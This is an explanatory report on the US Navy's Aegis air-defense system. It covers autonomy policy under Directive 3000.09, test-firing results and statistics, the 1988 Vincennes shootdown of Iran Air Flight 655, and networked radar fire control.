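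This supports Scharre's view of the Navy but also shows the limits of the Navy's experience. Crews mostly see peacetime traffic. Hawley said that however well people train, "what nails you is the unexpected and the surprises." Scharre agrees, and claims only that Aegis crews have managed the system safely "at least during peacetime." Testing a rule with the key on red shows how it responds to the aircraft present that week, but the aircraft in a war will be different.

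Some tracks will belong to an enemy who is trying to fool the system. Suppose the enemy works out the hypothetical missile rule from the last section, which covers tracks below 100 meters that are faster than 250 meters per second. The enemy could then send drones too slow to trigger the rule, and the ship would not fire at them until a person noticed and either fired manually or changed the rule.

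Aegis also differs from SUBSAFE in that a captain who reduces the risk of a wrong shot may make the ship easier to sink, whereas keeping a submarine from leaking also makes it better at fighting. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a similar conflict in his study of American nuclear weapons, which had to be ready to launch at any moment but could never go off by accident. He had expected to find support for high-reliability theory, but he found a long series of close calls and decided that Perrow was mostly right.

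Montgomery thinks the Navy is now too cautious. The paper opens with an invented attack on the destroyer Nitze near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to wait for permission to fire, as is normal in peacetime, and missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship before people can react. The timing is realistic, since a missile that fast left the crew and the computer about 4 seconds to launch an interceptor in the earlier example.

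The paper proposes building systems that operators can understand and predict, so that they will trust the machine to act by itself. That would help with the confusing doctrine statements. But Montgomery says operators also distrust the system because any radar sometimes detects things that do not exist and misses things that do, especially near a coast. More trust would make these errors more dangerous unless the radar also improved. A narrow Auto-Special rule for very fast, low-flying objects seems a better answer to the Nitze attack, since few harmless aircraft would match it. The captain would still have to activate the rule and turn the key before the missiles appeared.

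### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It may soon change again. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated November 3, still uses the 2023 text, which appears to be the latest public version.

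Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has turned it on. The full definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. Auto-Special fits this definition, though the directive does not mention it by name. Semi-Auto and Auto SM do not fit it, because a person has to order each shot.

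New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. A system that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs it too, so Aegis could not escape the review just because its crews usually work in Manual. It can escape it under a separate exemption. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, prints the directive's text with his own comments. The exemption covers systems that meet all of these conditions:

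- An operator supervises the system.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.
- It is for local defense against attacks that are "time-critical" or that could saturate the defenses.
- It defends an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

A destroyer that uses Auto-Special to defend itself against a missile raid meets all four conditions of the exemption. A crewed aircraft counts as materiel, according to Scharre's comments, so the exemption does not limit Auto-Special to missiles. The exemption fits less well when a captain uses Auto-Special against a few slow aircraft that people have plenty of time to examine, because such an attack is neither time-critical nor large. It is also unclear how far away a carrier can be before defending it no longer counts as "local", although the directive allows defense over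 a network.

Systems that qualify for the exemption must still follow the directive's other rules. They must go through realistic testing, and operators need clear procedures for turning automatic functions on and off. Engagements must stay within time and area limits that match the commander's intentions. If the system cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or get operator input. The distance limit in a doctrine statement is one way to set the area.

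The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. For Aegis, the directive therefore leaves much of the choice to the Navy and its captains. It would allow one captain to sail for months with no weapons doctrine active and another to use Auto-Special as soon as a time-critical attack seemed likely, as long as both obeyed the law of war and their rules of engagement.

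The 2023 version added another exemption, for supervised systems that defend remotely operated or autonomous vessels. Scharre notes that the Pentagon could now put Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval, and that this exemption does not require the attack to be time-critical or large. The operator who could stop a mistaken shot would then be off the ship and would depend on a communications link to it.

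## What test firings show about Aegis against several missiles at once

The 70 percent hit rate in the twelve-missile example is an assumption. The Navy keeps the real figure secret, so outsiders have to judge Aegis largely by its test firings. Those tests also matter for the automatic modes, because letting a ship fire without waiting for a person is worth the risk only if the ship can then stop the raid.

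### Ticonderoga's trials in 1983 and 1984

The naval historian Norman Friedman recalls in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* that much simpler air defense systems had not worked entirely well by 1982. Critics thought Aegis went beyond what was practical.

Early test results helped critics of Aegis. In one series of firings, Ticonderoga hit only six of 18 target drones. The usual explanation was poor crew training.

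In April 1984 the Navy tested Ticonderoga again off Puerto Rico, over eight days and at a cost of $30 million. This time the ship destroyed 10 of 11 drones. The drone that got through was one of four launched together. Two of the four attacked Ticonderoga, one attacked an imaginary battleship 17 miles away, and the one that survived attacked an imaginary oiler (a ship that carries fuel for the fleet) 9 miles away. Navy officials said Aegis failed to detect that drone because it crossed the beams of several jammers and because of heavy chaff.

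Ticonderoga therefore stopped 91 percent of the drones in the trial but did not stop every drone in that raid. Aegis was meant to resist both jammers and chaff, which makes the Navy's explanation less reassuring than it may sound.

Still, Maritime Reporter (1985) listed the test firings and the deployment off Lebanon among the main reasons Congress approved the first Arleigh Burke destroyer.

### The dispute over how hard the tests were

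People doubted the targets from the start. In its *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, urged the Secretary of Defense to watch a Navy plan to modify a target "to fully test Aegis." The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, acknowledged in its *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983* that the Navy used the targets it had, and that these did not represent the full range of real threats.

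*Weapons Testing* (1988), a GAO report that four House members requested in 1987, examines the Pentagon's testing of six new weapons, including the version of Aegis planned for the new destroyers. The case for that version relied partly on the cruiser trials of 1983, 1984 and 1986.

GAO's main complaint was that the crews knew too much about the tests in advance. Aircraft dropped chaff and left the area before each jamming test, which gave away the time and direction. The crews also received notices of when to expect a test, to within six to eight hours, and of which aircraft would launch the drones, so they could work out the type of drone. Safety rules also limited the drones to one predictable sector, and the Navy's own testers said it took no "mental magician" to know the direction.

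In September 1983, Ticonderoga's radar was not working properly, and the ship returned to port for outside help before finishing the trial. A special engineering unit fixed more faults before the April 1984 trial. Test officials called this kind of maintenance typical, but GAO pointed out that a ship in combat may be unable to leave for repairs. The repairs also make it hard to tell how much of the better score in 1984 came from a better-trained crew.

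That score may have been unusual. GAO found that the cruisers' success rates were generally consistent across these trials except in April 1984, but the public version of its report omits how that trial differed. Since Ticonderoga hit 10 of 11 drones in that trial, its success rate was probably higher than in the others, which would mean that the 1986 trials went less well.

GAO concluded that the lack of stress had biased the results in favor of Aegis. It had no significant objection to the sailors who operated the system, though it had found unusually skilled "golden crews" in tests of other weapons.

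The Navy's testers replied that they could not avoid the limits of the test ranges because they could not measure results properly in the open ocean. GAO answered that equipment for controlling drones far out at sea already existed, and that using live warheads would make it much easier to tell whether an interceptor had worked.

Their other reply was that the warnings did not matter, because Aegis could operate without human intervention. This is partly right, since a surprised crew does not delay the shot in Auto-Special. But the crew still writes the rules, adjusts the radar's sensitivity in different directions and turns the key of the Fire Inhibit Switch, all of which is easier when they know what is coming. The Navy also normally has a person order each shot, so a test without surprise leaves out much of what could go wrong on a typical ship.

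GAO also objected that the Navy had set no numerical standard for success. The testers said they would never have enough missiles and targets for statistically valid results. GAO accepted that, but thought the Navy could still state how well Aegis ought to perform.

### The chance of stopping every missile

The Navy now has a requirement of this kind for ships defending themselves. It is called the probability of raid annihilation, and it means the chance of defeating every missile in a raid. If the outcomes are independent, the chances for each missile multiply, as in the earlier raid formula. When the ship's probability p of stopping each missile is 95 percent, its chance of stopping a whole raid of eight is

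0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

A ship that stops 19 out of 20 missiles would still be hit in about a third of eight-missile raids. To stop all eight 90 percent of the time, it would need about a 98.7 percent chance of stopping each missile.

Small errors in p therefore matter a lot, and a short trial cannot measure p accurately. With 10 hits in 11 attempts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 59 percent to nearly 100 percent. Across that range, the chance of stopping all eight missiles in a raid could be anywhere from 1 percent to 98 percent.

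The outcomes may also depend on one another, because a single fault or jammer can affect the defense against every missile. Suppose something goes wrong in 5 percent of raids and all eight missiles get through, while in the rest the ship stops all eight. Each missile still has a 5 percent chance of getting through, but the ship now stops the entire raid 95 percent of the time instead of 66 percent. The average number of hits is 0.4 per raid in both cases, but here the ship takes eight hits whenever the defense fails.

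A large raid can also lower p itself. The first missiles get free illuminators and an officer's full attention, while later ones may have to wait. If the ship has a 95 percent chance against each of the first four missiles and an 80 percent chance against each of the last four, its chance of stopping all eight is

0.95⁴ × 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.33

Tests against one missile at a time cannot reveal this drop, however many of them the Navy carries out.

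### The raids the Navy planned and the raids it flew

Congress created the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, in 1983 because it worried that the services were not testing weapons realistically. The office's annual reports show that the harder Aegis tests were often delayed. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal year 2010 reported that air defense tests of upgraded cruisers had slipped to 2011, and that the Navy was considering deploying one of the ships before testing.

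Even an ordinary test could be dangerous. In its 2014 report, DOT&E describes how a target drone struck the cruiser Chancellorsville during development testing. The repairs delayed the start of the cruiser's formal operational tests from the summer of 2014 to early 2015. Those tests and the ones that followed had further trouble:

| Test | Plan | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellorsville, early 2015 | One live firing and four other events at sea | The Navy postponed the firing for lack of a target and did not complete two of the other events | DOT&E, 2015 |
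| Cruiser, December 2015 | A raid of supersonic and subsonic sea-skimming missiles | Weather and scheduling problems prevented it | DOT&E, 2016 |
| Destroyer, March 2016 | A live firing at supersonic and subsonic targets | The Navy postponed it because of a problem with target availability | DOT&E, 2016 |
| Destroyer, fiscal 2017 | Supersonic sea-skimming missiles in a stream, one behind another | The Navy flew the raid, but DOT&E gave no score | DOT&E, 2017 |
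| Cruiser Mobile Bay, summer 2018 | A raid of subsonic missiles | The ship intercepted every target, but the raid differed so much from the plan that the test missed its objectives | DOT&E, 2018 |
| Mobile Bay, summer 2018 | Small boats, a subsonic missile raid and a drone in one attack | The Navy reduced the attack to the drone | DOT&E, 2018 |
| Destroyer, fiscal 2019 | Two events with supersonic missiles | The Navy postponed both because of ship schedules and target availability | DOT&E, 2019 |

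These are ordinary reasons for delay, and nothing in the reports suggests that the Navy was hiding failures. But the delays left more results against single targets, which are easier to arrange, than against mixed raids. In 2016, DOT&E wrote that 12 live tests suggested Aegis was performing about as well as before against single subsonic missiles and single supersonic missiles diving from high altitude, but added that this was "not necessarily operationally relevant."

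Results were worse when the attacks became more realistic. In 2017, DOT&E reported "multiple challenges" in defending against harder raids. Software changes meant to handle certain difficult attacks failed in development tests. A separate fix worked as designed but did not fully solve the problem that prompted it. DOT&E put its detailed assessment of these versions in a classified report in June 2019.

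The most impressive recent test was off Hawaii in October 2023. The destroyer Carl M. Levin faced two short-range ballistic missiles and two drones imitating subsonic cruise missiles, according to Defense Daily, and NAVSEA's *US Navy and MDA Successfully Intercept Multiple Targets* (2023) describes the interceptions as successful. A similar test in November 2014 was easier than planned, because the crew fired only one SM-3 alongside an SM-2 when the plan had called for two SM-3s. The 2023 result is good evidence that a destroyer can handle two different kinds of attack together, but four targets are far fewer than in the raids Aegis was built to counter.

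The newest report, DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal 2025, published in March 2026, finds too little data to judge the overall effectiveness of the current Baseline 9 series or of Baseline 10, the version with the SPY-6 radar. Its assessment of one Baseline 9 version is classified. In March 2025, mechanical and electrical problems on the cruiser Chosin cut a test short, and exercises in tracking aircraft and missiles revealed performance problems in Aegis and in the network that shares radar data between ships. By then, Aegis destroyers had been shooting down missiles in combat for more than a year.

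From 2015 to 2017, DOT&E also reported that unstable operator consoles had disrupted tests, and in fiscal 2025 it still had concerns about the stability of the Aegis display software. If a display fails in Semi-Auto, the crew may be unable to order a necessary shot. If one fails in Auto-Special, the computer might keep firing while the crew members who are supposed to stop mistakes cannot see its targets.

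### Simulating a raid

Live tests alone cannot settle how Aegis would do against a large raid. Suppose the Navy wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a ship has at least a 90 percent chance of stopping eight missiles. The ship would have to defeat 29 raids in a row, because

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

is the first result below 5 percent. That takes 232 drones, and it covers only one kind of raid in one set of conditions. The April 1984 trial used 11.

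Safety also limits testing. The Navy cannot fly supersonic drones straight at a crewed ship, so it gets little data on the last few miles of an attack, where the short-range defenses matter most. It therefore wants to estimate the probability of raid annihilation by running many computer simulations of raids, with different missiles, weather and jamming, and counting how often the ship stops every missile.

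The Navy first has to establish, in three steps, that the simulation is good enough. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Validation compares its results with real events, such as live firings. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation is reliable enough for a particular purpose. A simulation might pass for long-range defense but fail for close-range if nobody has real close-range data to compare it with.

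In the 1980s, GAO found "meaningful differences" between engagements simulated at the Aegis test site in Moorestown, New Jersey, and engagements at sea, although program documents said that sea trials had confirmed the site's results.

For years, DOT&E proposed putting Aegis on an uncrewed, remotely controlled test ship so that drones could attack it at close range. It said in 2014 that nobody could accredit a simulation for this purpose without such a ship. In February 2016, the Secretary of Defense ordered the Navy to buy the parts that would take longest to obtain. The Navy budgeted for a single panel of the new radar, then removed all funding for the test ship in fiscal 2017.

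By 2018, DOT&E's only recommendation was for an accredited simulation. The Navy was also improving the equipment that destroys a supersonic drone in flight if the drone becomes dangerous, which might allow test attacks to come closer to crewed ships. In 2019, DOT&E said the Navy had not yet demonstrated this in realistic conditions.

In 2014 the Navy planned to have its simulation ready by 2020. The Navy now expects to accredit the simulation for Baseline 10 in fiscal 2028, so nobody has yet used an accredited simulation to show that Baseline 10 meets its raid requirement. Simulation testing is further along for the Zumwalt destroyers, which do not use Aegis. Their program office recommended accreditation after a review in December 2024, and testers finished the simulated raids in May 2025, although DOT&E was still working with them on how to use the results.

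According to DOT&E's *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer*, which covers the newest Aegis destroyers, the available drones do not fully imitate the most difficult anti-ship missiles. The Navy checks the simulation against live firings at those drones, so even if the simulation is accredited, its predictions will be least certain for the missiles that are hardest to stop.

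## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

Crews in the Navy's test firings had to hit drones, but in the Persian Gulf in 1988 they first had to work out which aircraft were dangerous, in airspace that Iranian fighters shared with airliners. On July 3, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes fired two SM-2 missiles at what they believed was an Iranian F-14. It was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died, including, by Singer's count, 66 children.

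The main record of the shootdown is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could check the crew's memories against magnetic tapes of the ship's radar tracks and many of its operators' button presses. The Pentagon cut many passages from the version it published in 1988, and a later release restores some of them.

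### A gun battle under an airway

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships. After Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark in 1987, US commanders received new guidance that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988, Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with civilian airlines. American ships also received warnings of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend.

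Early on July 3, the frigate Elmer Montgomery reported Iranian gunboats near a Pakistani merchant ship. Vincennes went north to investigate and sent its helicopter ahead. At 9:45 Iranian time, the helicopter's crew reported that one of the boats had fired at them. The two warships closed in and opened fire at 10:13. During the fight, Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, which the 1988 version of the report did not mention. The rules of engagement allowed this in pursuit of attackers who were still an imminent threat, and Fogarty thought the captain had applied the rules correctly.

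At 10:17, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The control tower did not warn the pilots about the fighting. Vincennes was within about a mile of the center of their route. Three minutes later, one of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other one. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center (CIC).

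### From takeoff to impact

The distances below are in nautical miles, and most of the figures come from the ship's tapes.

| Time | Distance | Altitude | Events on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | The radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
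| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship asks for and gets permission to fire |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude follow within the minute |
| 10:24:00 | 12 | 12,370 ft | The captain turns the firing key five seconds later |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile launches |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

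The operator who applied the "assumed enemy" label was following a local order that covered every track coming from Iran. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. His crew told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American force from another ship, that they would engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first.

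Rogers held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, partly because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. He expected his missiles to be less effective inside 10 miles, and an aircraft flying at 380 knots covers 10 nautical miles in about 95 seconds. At 10:21 one officer had jumped up and told him that the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised his hand to show that he had heard.

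Nobody on the airliner answered the warnings. Fogarty counted five on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. UPI (1988) reports that investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, counted seven and four. The airliner could not receive the military frequency. The airline told its crews to listen to the civilian one at all times, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers.

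It is also unclear whether the pilots would have understood that the warnings were meant for them. On the civilian frequency, Vincennes called an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed. Fogarty concluded that warnings like these did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The last warning, sent by the nearby frigate USS Sides about a minute before the launch, appears to have included the airliner's transponder code. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the crew of Vincennes got permission to aim a fire control radar at it, but the tapes show that they had not completed the steps for this a minute later. The radar would not have warned the pilots anyway, because airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects such radars.

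### The false military code

The airliner's transponder sent code 6760 throughout the flight in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Aegis automatically interrogated every air track within a set range once a minute, and the tapes show no other code from the airliner.

The identification supervisor was also interrogating the aircraft manually through a separate control unit. At about 10:20 he reported a reply of 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s.

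According to the Department of Defense report, the ship probably attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner because its control unit accepted replies only from an area that the operator selected, and that area did not follow the aircraft. The supervisor had selected the area around Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 knots moves 7.5 nautical miles in 90 seconds. The unit was therefore still accepting replies from the airport, where military aircraft were on the ground. The weather that day bent radio waves along the surface and could have carried a reply from one of them to the ship. Fogarty could not determine which aircraft had sent the reply.

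The supervisor announced on the ship's internal voice circuit that the track might be an F-14. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens, so people who looked at them afterward saw a colleague's guess displayed next to the radar's measurements.

### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens, each 42 inches square, that mapped the battle and showed each track's position, course, speed and identity, but not its live altitude. To find an aircraft's altitude, an officer had to select its track and read a number on a small display at a console. The number did not show whether the aircraft was climbing, so the officer had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one.

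When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator, began calling out updates whenever the voice circuit was free. He wanted to be sure the officers had not forgotten the aircraft while they fought the boats. Several people heard him report that the aircraft was descending, though his own display showed it climbing.

Fogarty suggested that he had either misread the display or called out only the distance, which listeners took for the altitude. This is plausible because the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, so "twelve" would have been correct for both. Over the next 20 seconds or so, the distance fell to 10 miles while the altitude rose to nearly 13,000 feet.

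But some of the crew remembered a descent that began at 20 miles or more, before these updates. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people already convinced they faced an F-14 unconsciously changed the evidence to fit. Memory may have added to the confusion. The ship's report after the shootdown put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, which matches the airliner's altitude as it fell, about 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

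Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal, and he criticized Rogers's air defense adviser for passing it on without checking the display in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had determined Rogers's decision. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers already believed it was an F-14 but did not fire. By the time he fired, he had heard that it was descending, but it was also 8 miles closer and almost at the distance where he thought he had to act. The record does not show how much each of these influenced his decision.

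Crowe's first public statements contained the same errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares them with Fogarty's findings. Crowe said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, but it was climbing at about 440 miles per hour inside the corridor. A display may have contributed to the error about the corridor too, because the corridor was 20 nautical miles wide but appeared on the adviser's screen as a single line. The airliner was a little over 3 miles from the center, and Rogers counted this against it.

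### One aircraft with two track numbers

Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. Sides also detected it and reported it as 4131 over Link 11, the network the ships used to share tracks. The ships needed a common number for the aircraft, so Vincennes changed to 4131. At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the network and used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman.

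From then on, anyone on Vincennes who typed in the airliner's old number would have received another aircraft's data. The tapes show that one operator called up that number, 4474, for five seconds. The other aircraft was flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, very close to the other aircraft's, although the tapes never show the airliner going faster than 385 knots. However, the crew reported an altitude of 7,800 feet, which does not match the other aircraft's.

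Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the network because Link 11 never assigned the airliner's later track number, 4131, to two aircraft at once. Someone could still have used the old number. Investigators could not check whether the three people who mattered most did so, because they could not recover what Rogers, his air defense adviser and the tactical action officer (TAO) had called up on their consoles.

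### What people had to do before the missiles launched

Fogarty does not name the engagement setting. Singer says it was Semi-Automatic. The button presses are consistent with that or with a manual engagement, and they rule out Auto-Special, in which the computer fires unless somebody stops it.

When the anti-air warfare coordinator pressed the buttons to assign a weapon and engage the aircraft, the system repeatedly displayed a message to select a weapon first. Meanwhile, the missile systems supervisor kept asking for permission to use an illuminator, which the coordinator had not finished authorizing. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The supervisor then asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and pressed "firing authorize". The first missile launched 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. It probably would not have launched if any one of the three men had not acted.

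Rogers had earlier moved his most trusted air defense officer to a seat beside him to advise him and report to Less by radio. The coordinator's post went to an officer who had not finished qualifying for it. As a result, nobody was checking the air picture independently. The voice circuit was also so overloaded that the crew had to switch between two channels.

### Singer's case that the crew deferred to the computer

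Before the Navy published its findings, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that investigators blamed the operators rather than Aegis. Singer disagrees. He writes that Aegis displayed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an F-14, and that none of the 18 people on the command team would challenge the computer. He adds that the Navy trusted Aegis so much that it let the team fire without asking a senior officer.

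Most of this does not fit the record. A crew member labeled the track an F-14 based on an IFF reply that C&D had never assigned to it. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell an aircraft's size. The computer had the right code and altitude throughout. One officer did suggest that the aircraft was an airliner, and the crew did ask Less for permission. The crew's mistake was to trust one another's spoken reports over the computer. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on C&D's information, he "might not have engaged."

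Singer's claim about trust in Aegis outside the ship is better supported. Without a working data link, Less could not check the reports he received from Vincennes. According to Fogarty, Less agreed to the engagement partly because he had confidence in Aegis.

Two sailors on USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, recognized the aircraft as a regular passenger flight, and their captain decided that it was no threat. This gives some support to Singer's argument, but the crew of Sides had an easier decision because the aircraft was not flying toward their ship and they were not in the middle of a gun battle.

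### Whether a doctrine statement would have fired

Scharre blames people for the shootdown and argues that Aegis would not have fired at the airliner under a well-written doctrine statement. The tapes support him. For example, if the statement had required a speed above 450 knots, a falling altitude and a military IFF code that C&D had matched to the track, the airliner would have met none of the conditions. The computer also takes altitude from the radar or the transponder, so a misheard spoken report could not have changed the altitude it used.

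A bad automatic firing rule would have produced a worse decision than Captain Rogers made. The Vincennes had announced that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. If the crew had written that plan as an Auto-Special rule against "assumed enemy" tracks, the missiles would have launched about a minute and a half sooner.

The rules known to have been active on Vincennes had little effect on the engagement. One automatically labeled tracks as "assumed enemy", but only at speeds of at least 1,150 knots. Another was supposed to alert the crew to any aircraft approaching at a range of 30 to 15 miles, which seems to describe the airliner. However, the Fogarty report says that no target triggered an alert during the engagement, and does not explain why.

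Scharre's rule would have saved the 290 people on Flight 655, but it might also have spared an attacking F-14 that flew like an airliner. Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots and an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370, so speed hardly distinguished them. Iranian military aircraft also sometimes followed civilian routes and used Mode III. Rogers feared an attack by an aircraft that behaved much like Flight 655, possibly on a suicide mission.

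### Changes to displays and training

Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that had made every track from Iran an "assumed enemy", and the force in the Gulf revised its radio warnings. Fogarty recommended several changes to Aegis and its training:

- The large screens should be able to show altitude.
- The Navy should find a way to make the IFF control unit follow the selected aircraft.
- The Navy should review how it trained IFF operators.
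- Some drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, close to simulated enemy targets.

Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate the most important information from the rest. The Navy later started a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which tested new displays and training methods and studied how CIC teams weigh evidence.

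Nobody was punished. Crist had issued a letter of censure to one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn, according to the endorsements that the Department of Defense released. Crowe had argued that such a letter was supposed to be private and could not stay private after so much publicity.

An IFF unit that followed the aircraft would probably have prevented the false F-14 report, but it might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought that without that report, the crew would still have faced an approaching "assumed hostile" aircraft that was not answering, and would probably have acted the same way. A clear indication that the aircraft was climbing might have done more, since Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

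Little public evidence exists about how well the changes worked. Apart from Hawley's praise for the Navy's training, the main evidence is that 36 years passed before an American Aegis ship made a similar mistake, in 2024. The record is more impressive because the fleet grew a great deal in that time. But very few of its crews had to identify an airliner in minutes while fighting gunboats, so the record does not show how they would have done in Rogers's place.

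## Firing on another ship's or aircraft's radar data

In 1988, Vincennes and Sides shared tracks over Link 11, a tactical data link. A ship could use it to warn another about an aircraft over the horizon, but not to aim the other ship's missile. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a faster and more precise network whose data can be used for aiming. An Aegis ship with CEC can fire using only other units' measurements and hit a missile that its own radar has never detected.

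### Why an ordinary data link cannot aim a missile

On an ordinary link, each ship's computer turns its radar measurements into a track and shares the track with the other ships. The computer smooths several measurements to make the track, so the track lags when the target turns. The ship then waits its turn to send it. If the radar loses the target for a few seconds, the computer estimates the target's position, and the other ships receive that estimate. Zinger and Krill, in *Mountain Top*, give these delays and losses of contact as the reason CEC sends unprocessed measurements instead.

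Suppose that a report is 4 seconds old when another ship uses it. A missile flying at 300 meters per second has moved 1,200 meters, which the computer can allow for if the missile flew straight. But if it began a turn with sideways acceleration a just after the measurement, the predicted position is wrong after t seconds by about

½at²

If the missile turns at five times the acceleration of gravity, or 49 meters per second squared, a position predicted from data 4 seconds old is off by 392 meters. An illuminator beam one degree wide is about 440 meters across at 25 kilometers, so it reaches only 220 meters from its center and would miss the missile if pointed at the predicted position. With data half a second old, the error would be about 6 meters.

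### One track from many radars

Every unit in a CEC network sends the others its radar's measurements of distance, bearing and elevation, along with any IFF replies. Each unit then combines all the measurements in its own computer, as APL's staff describe in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). The early version of this computer had 30 commercial microprocessors because it had to handle the whole force's data. Since every computer does the same calculations on the same data, all of them should produce the same track with the same number. That would prevent the kind of confusion over track numbers that occurred in 1988.

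The pictures match only if every unit receives the data. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E judged CEC effective on ships with Aegis Baseline 9 but found that some messages did not consistently reach all the units in the network.

The combined track gives more weight to better measurements. If two radars measure the same coordinate as x₁ and x₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best estimate is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

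and its typical error is

σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

This helps a great deal because radars measure distance better than direction. Suppose a ship 40 kilometers from a target measures the distance to within 10 meters and the bearing to within a tenth of a degree, which is 70 meters at that range. A second ship, also 40 kilometers from the target but viewing it at a right angle to the first, can measure to within 10 meters in the direction where the first ship's error is 70 meters. Together they locate the target to within about 10 meters in both directions. CEC weights each new measurement by its accuracy in this way, using a Kalman filter, which also predicts how the target will move.

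First, however, the computer has to decide which measurements belong to the same object. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, treats this grouping as one of the three main features of any sensor network. Suppose two radars, each with a typical error of 100 meters, report objects 300 meters apart. Their reports of a single object would typically differ by √(100² + 100²), or 141 meters, and would differ by 300 meters or more about 3 percent of the time. The reports could therefore come from one aircraft or from two flying close together. If the computer wrongly merges a friendly fighter with a missile chasing it, it may attribute the fighter's IFF reply to the missile. If it wrongly splits one aircraft into two tracks, the second may have no IFF reply.

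Ships that share radar data also share false tracks. If each of ten ships produces one an hour, every crew sees ten an hour. CEC's designers therefore added processing to filter out false tracks that would have been tolerable on a single ship.

### Alignment, timing and lost connections

If a ship's recorded position or the measured direction of its radar is slightly off, the ship will place every target in the wrong spot. A directional error of a tenth of a degree moves a target 50 kilometers away by 87 meters. CEC corrects these errors through a process the Navy calls gridlock, which compares data from different radars on targets they can all detect. If one ship consistently places targets slightly left of where the others do, the computers calculate the misalignment and remove it.

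The units also have to agree on the time. A clock error of a tenth of a second shifts the calculated position of a missile flying at 900 meters per second by 90 meters. CEC equipment contains cesium atomic clocks, which the network keeps synchronized to within microseconds. The radio links need this precision, although missile tracking does not. Each unit has an electronically steered antenna that can communicate with only one other unit at a time, so both antennas must point at each other at the right moment, following a schedule that each unit calculates for itself.

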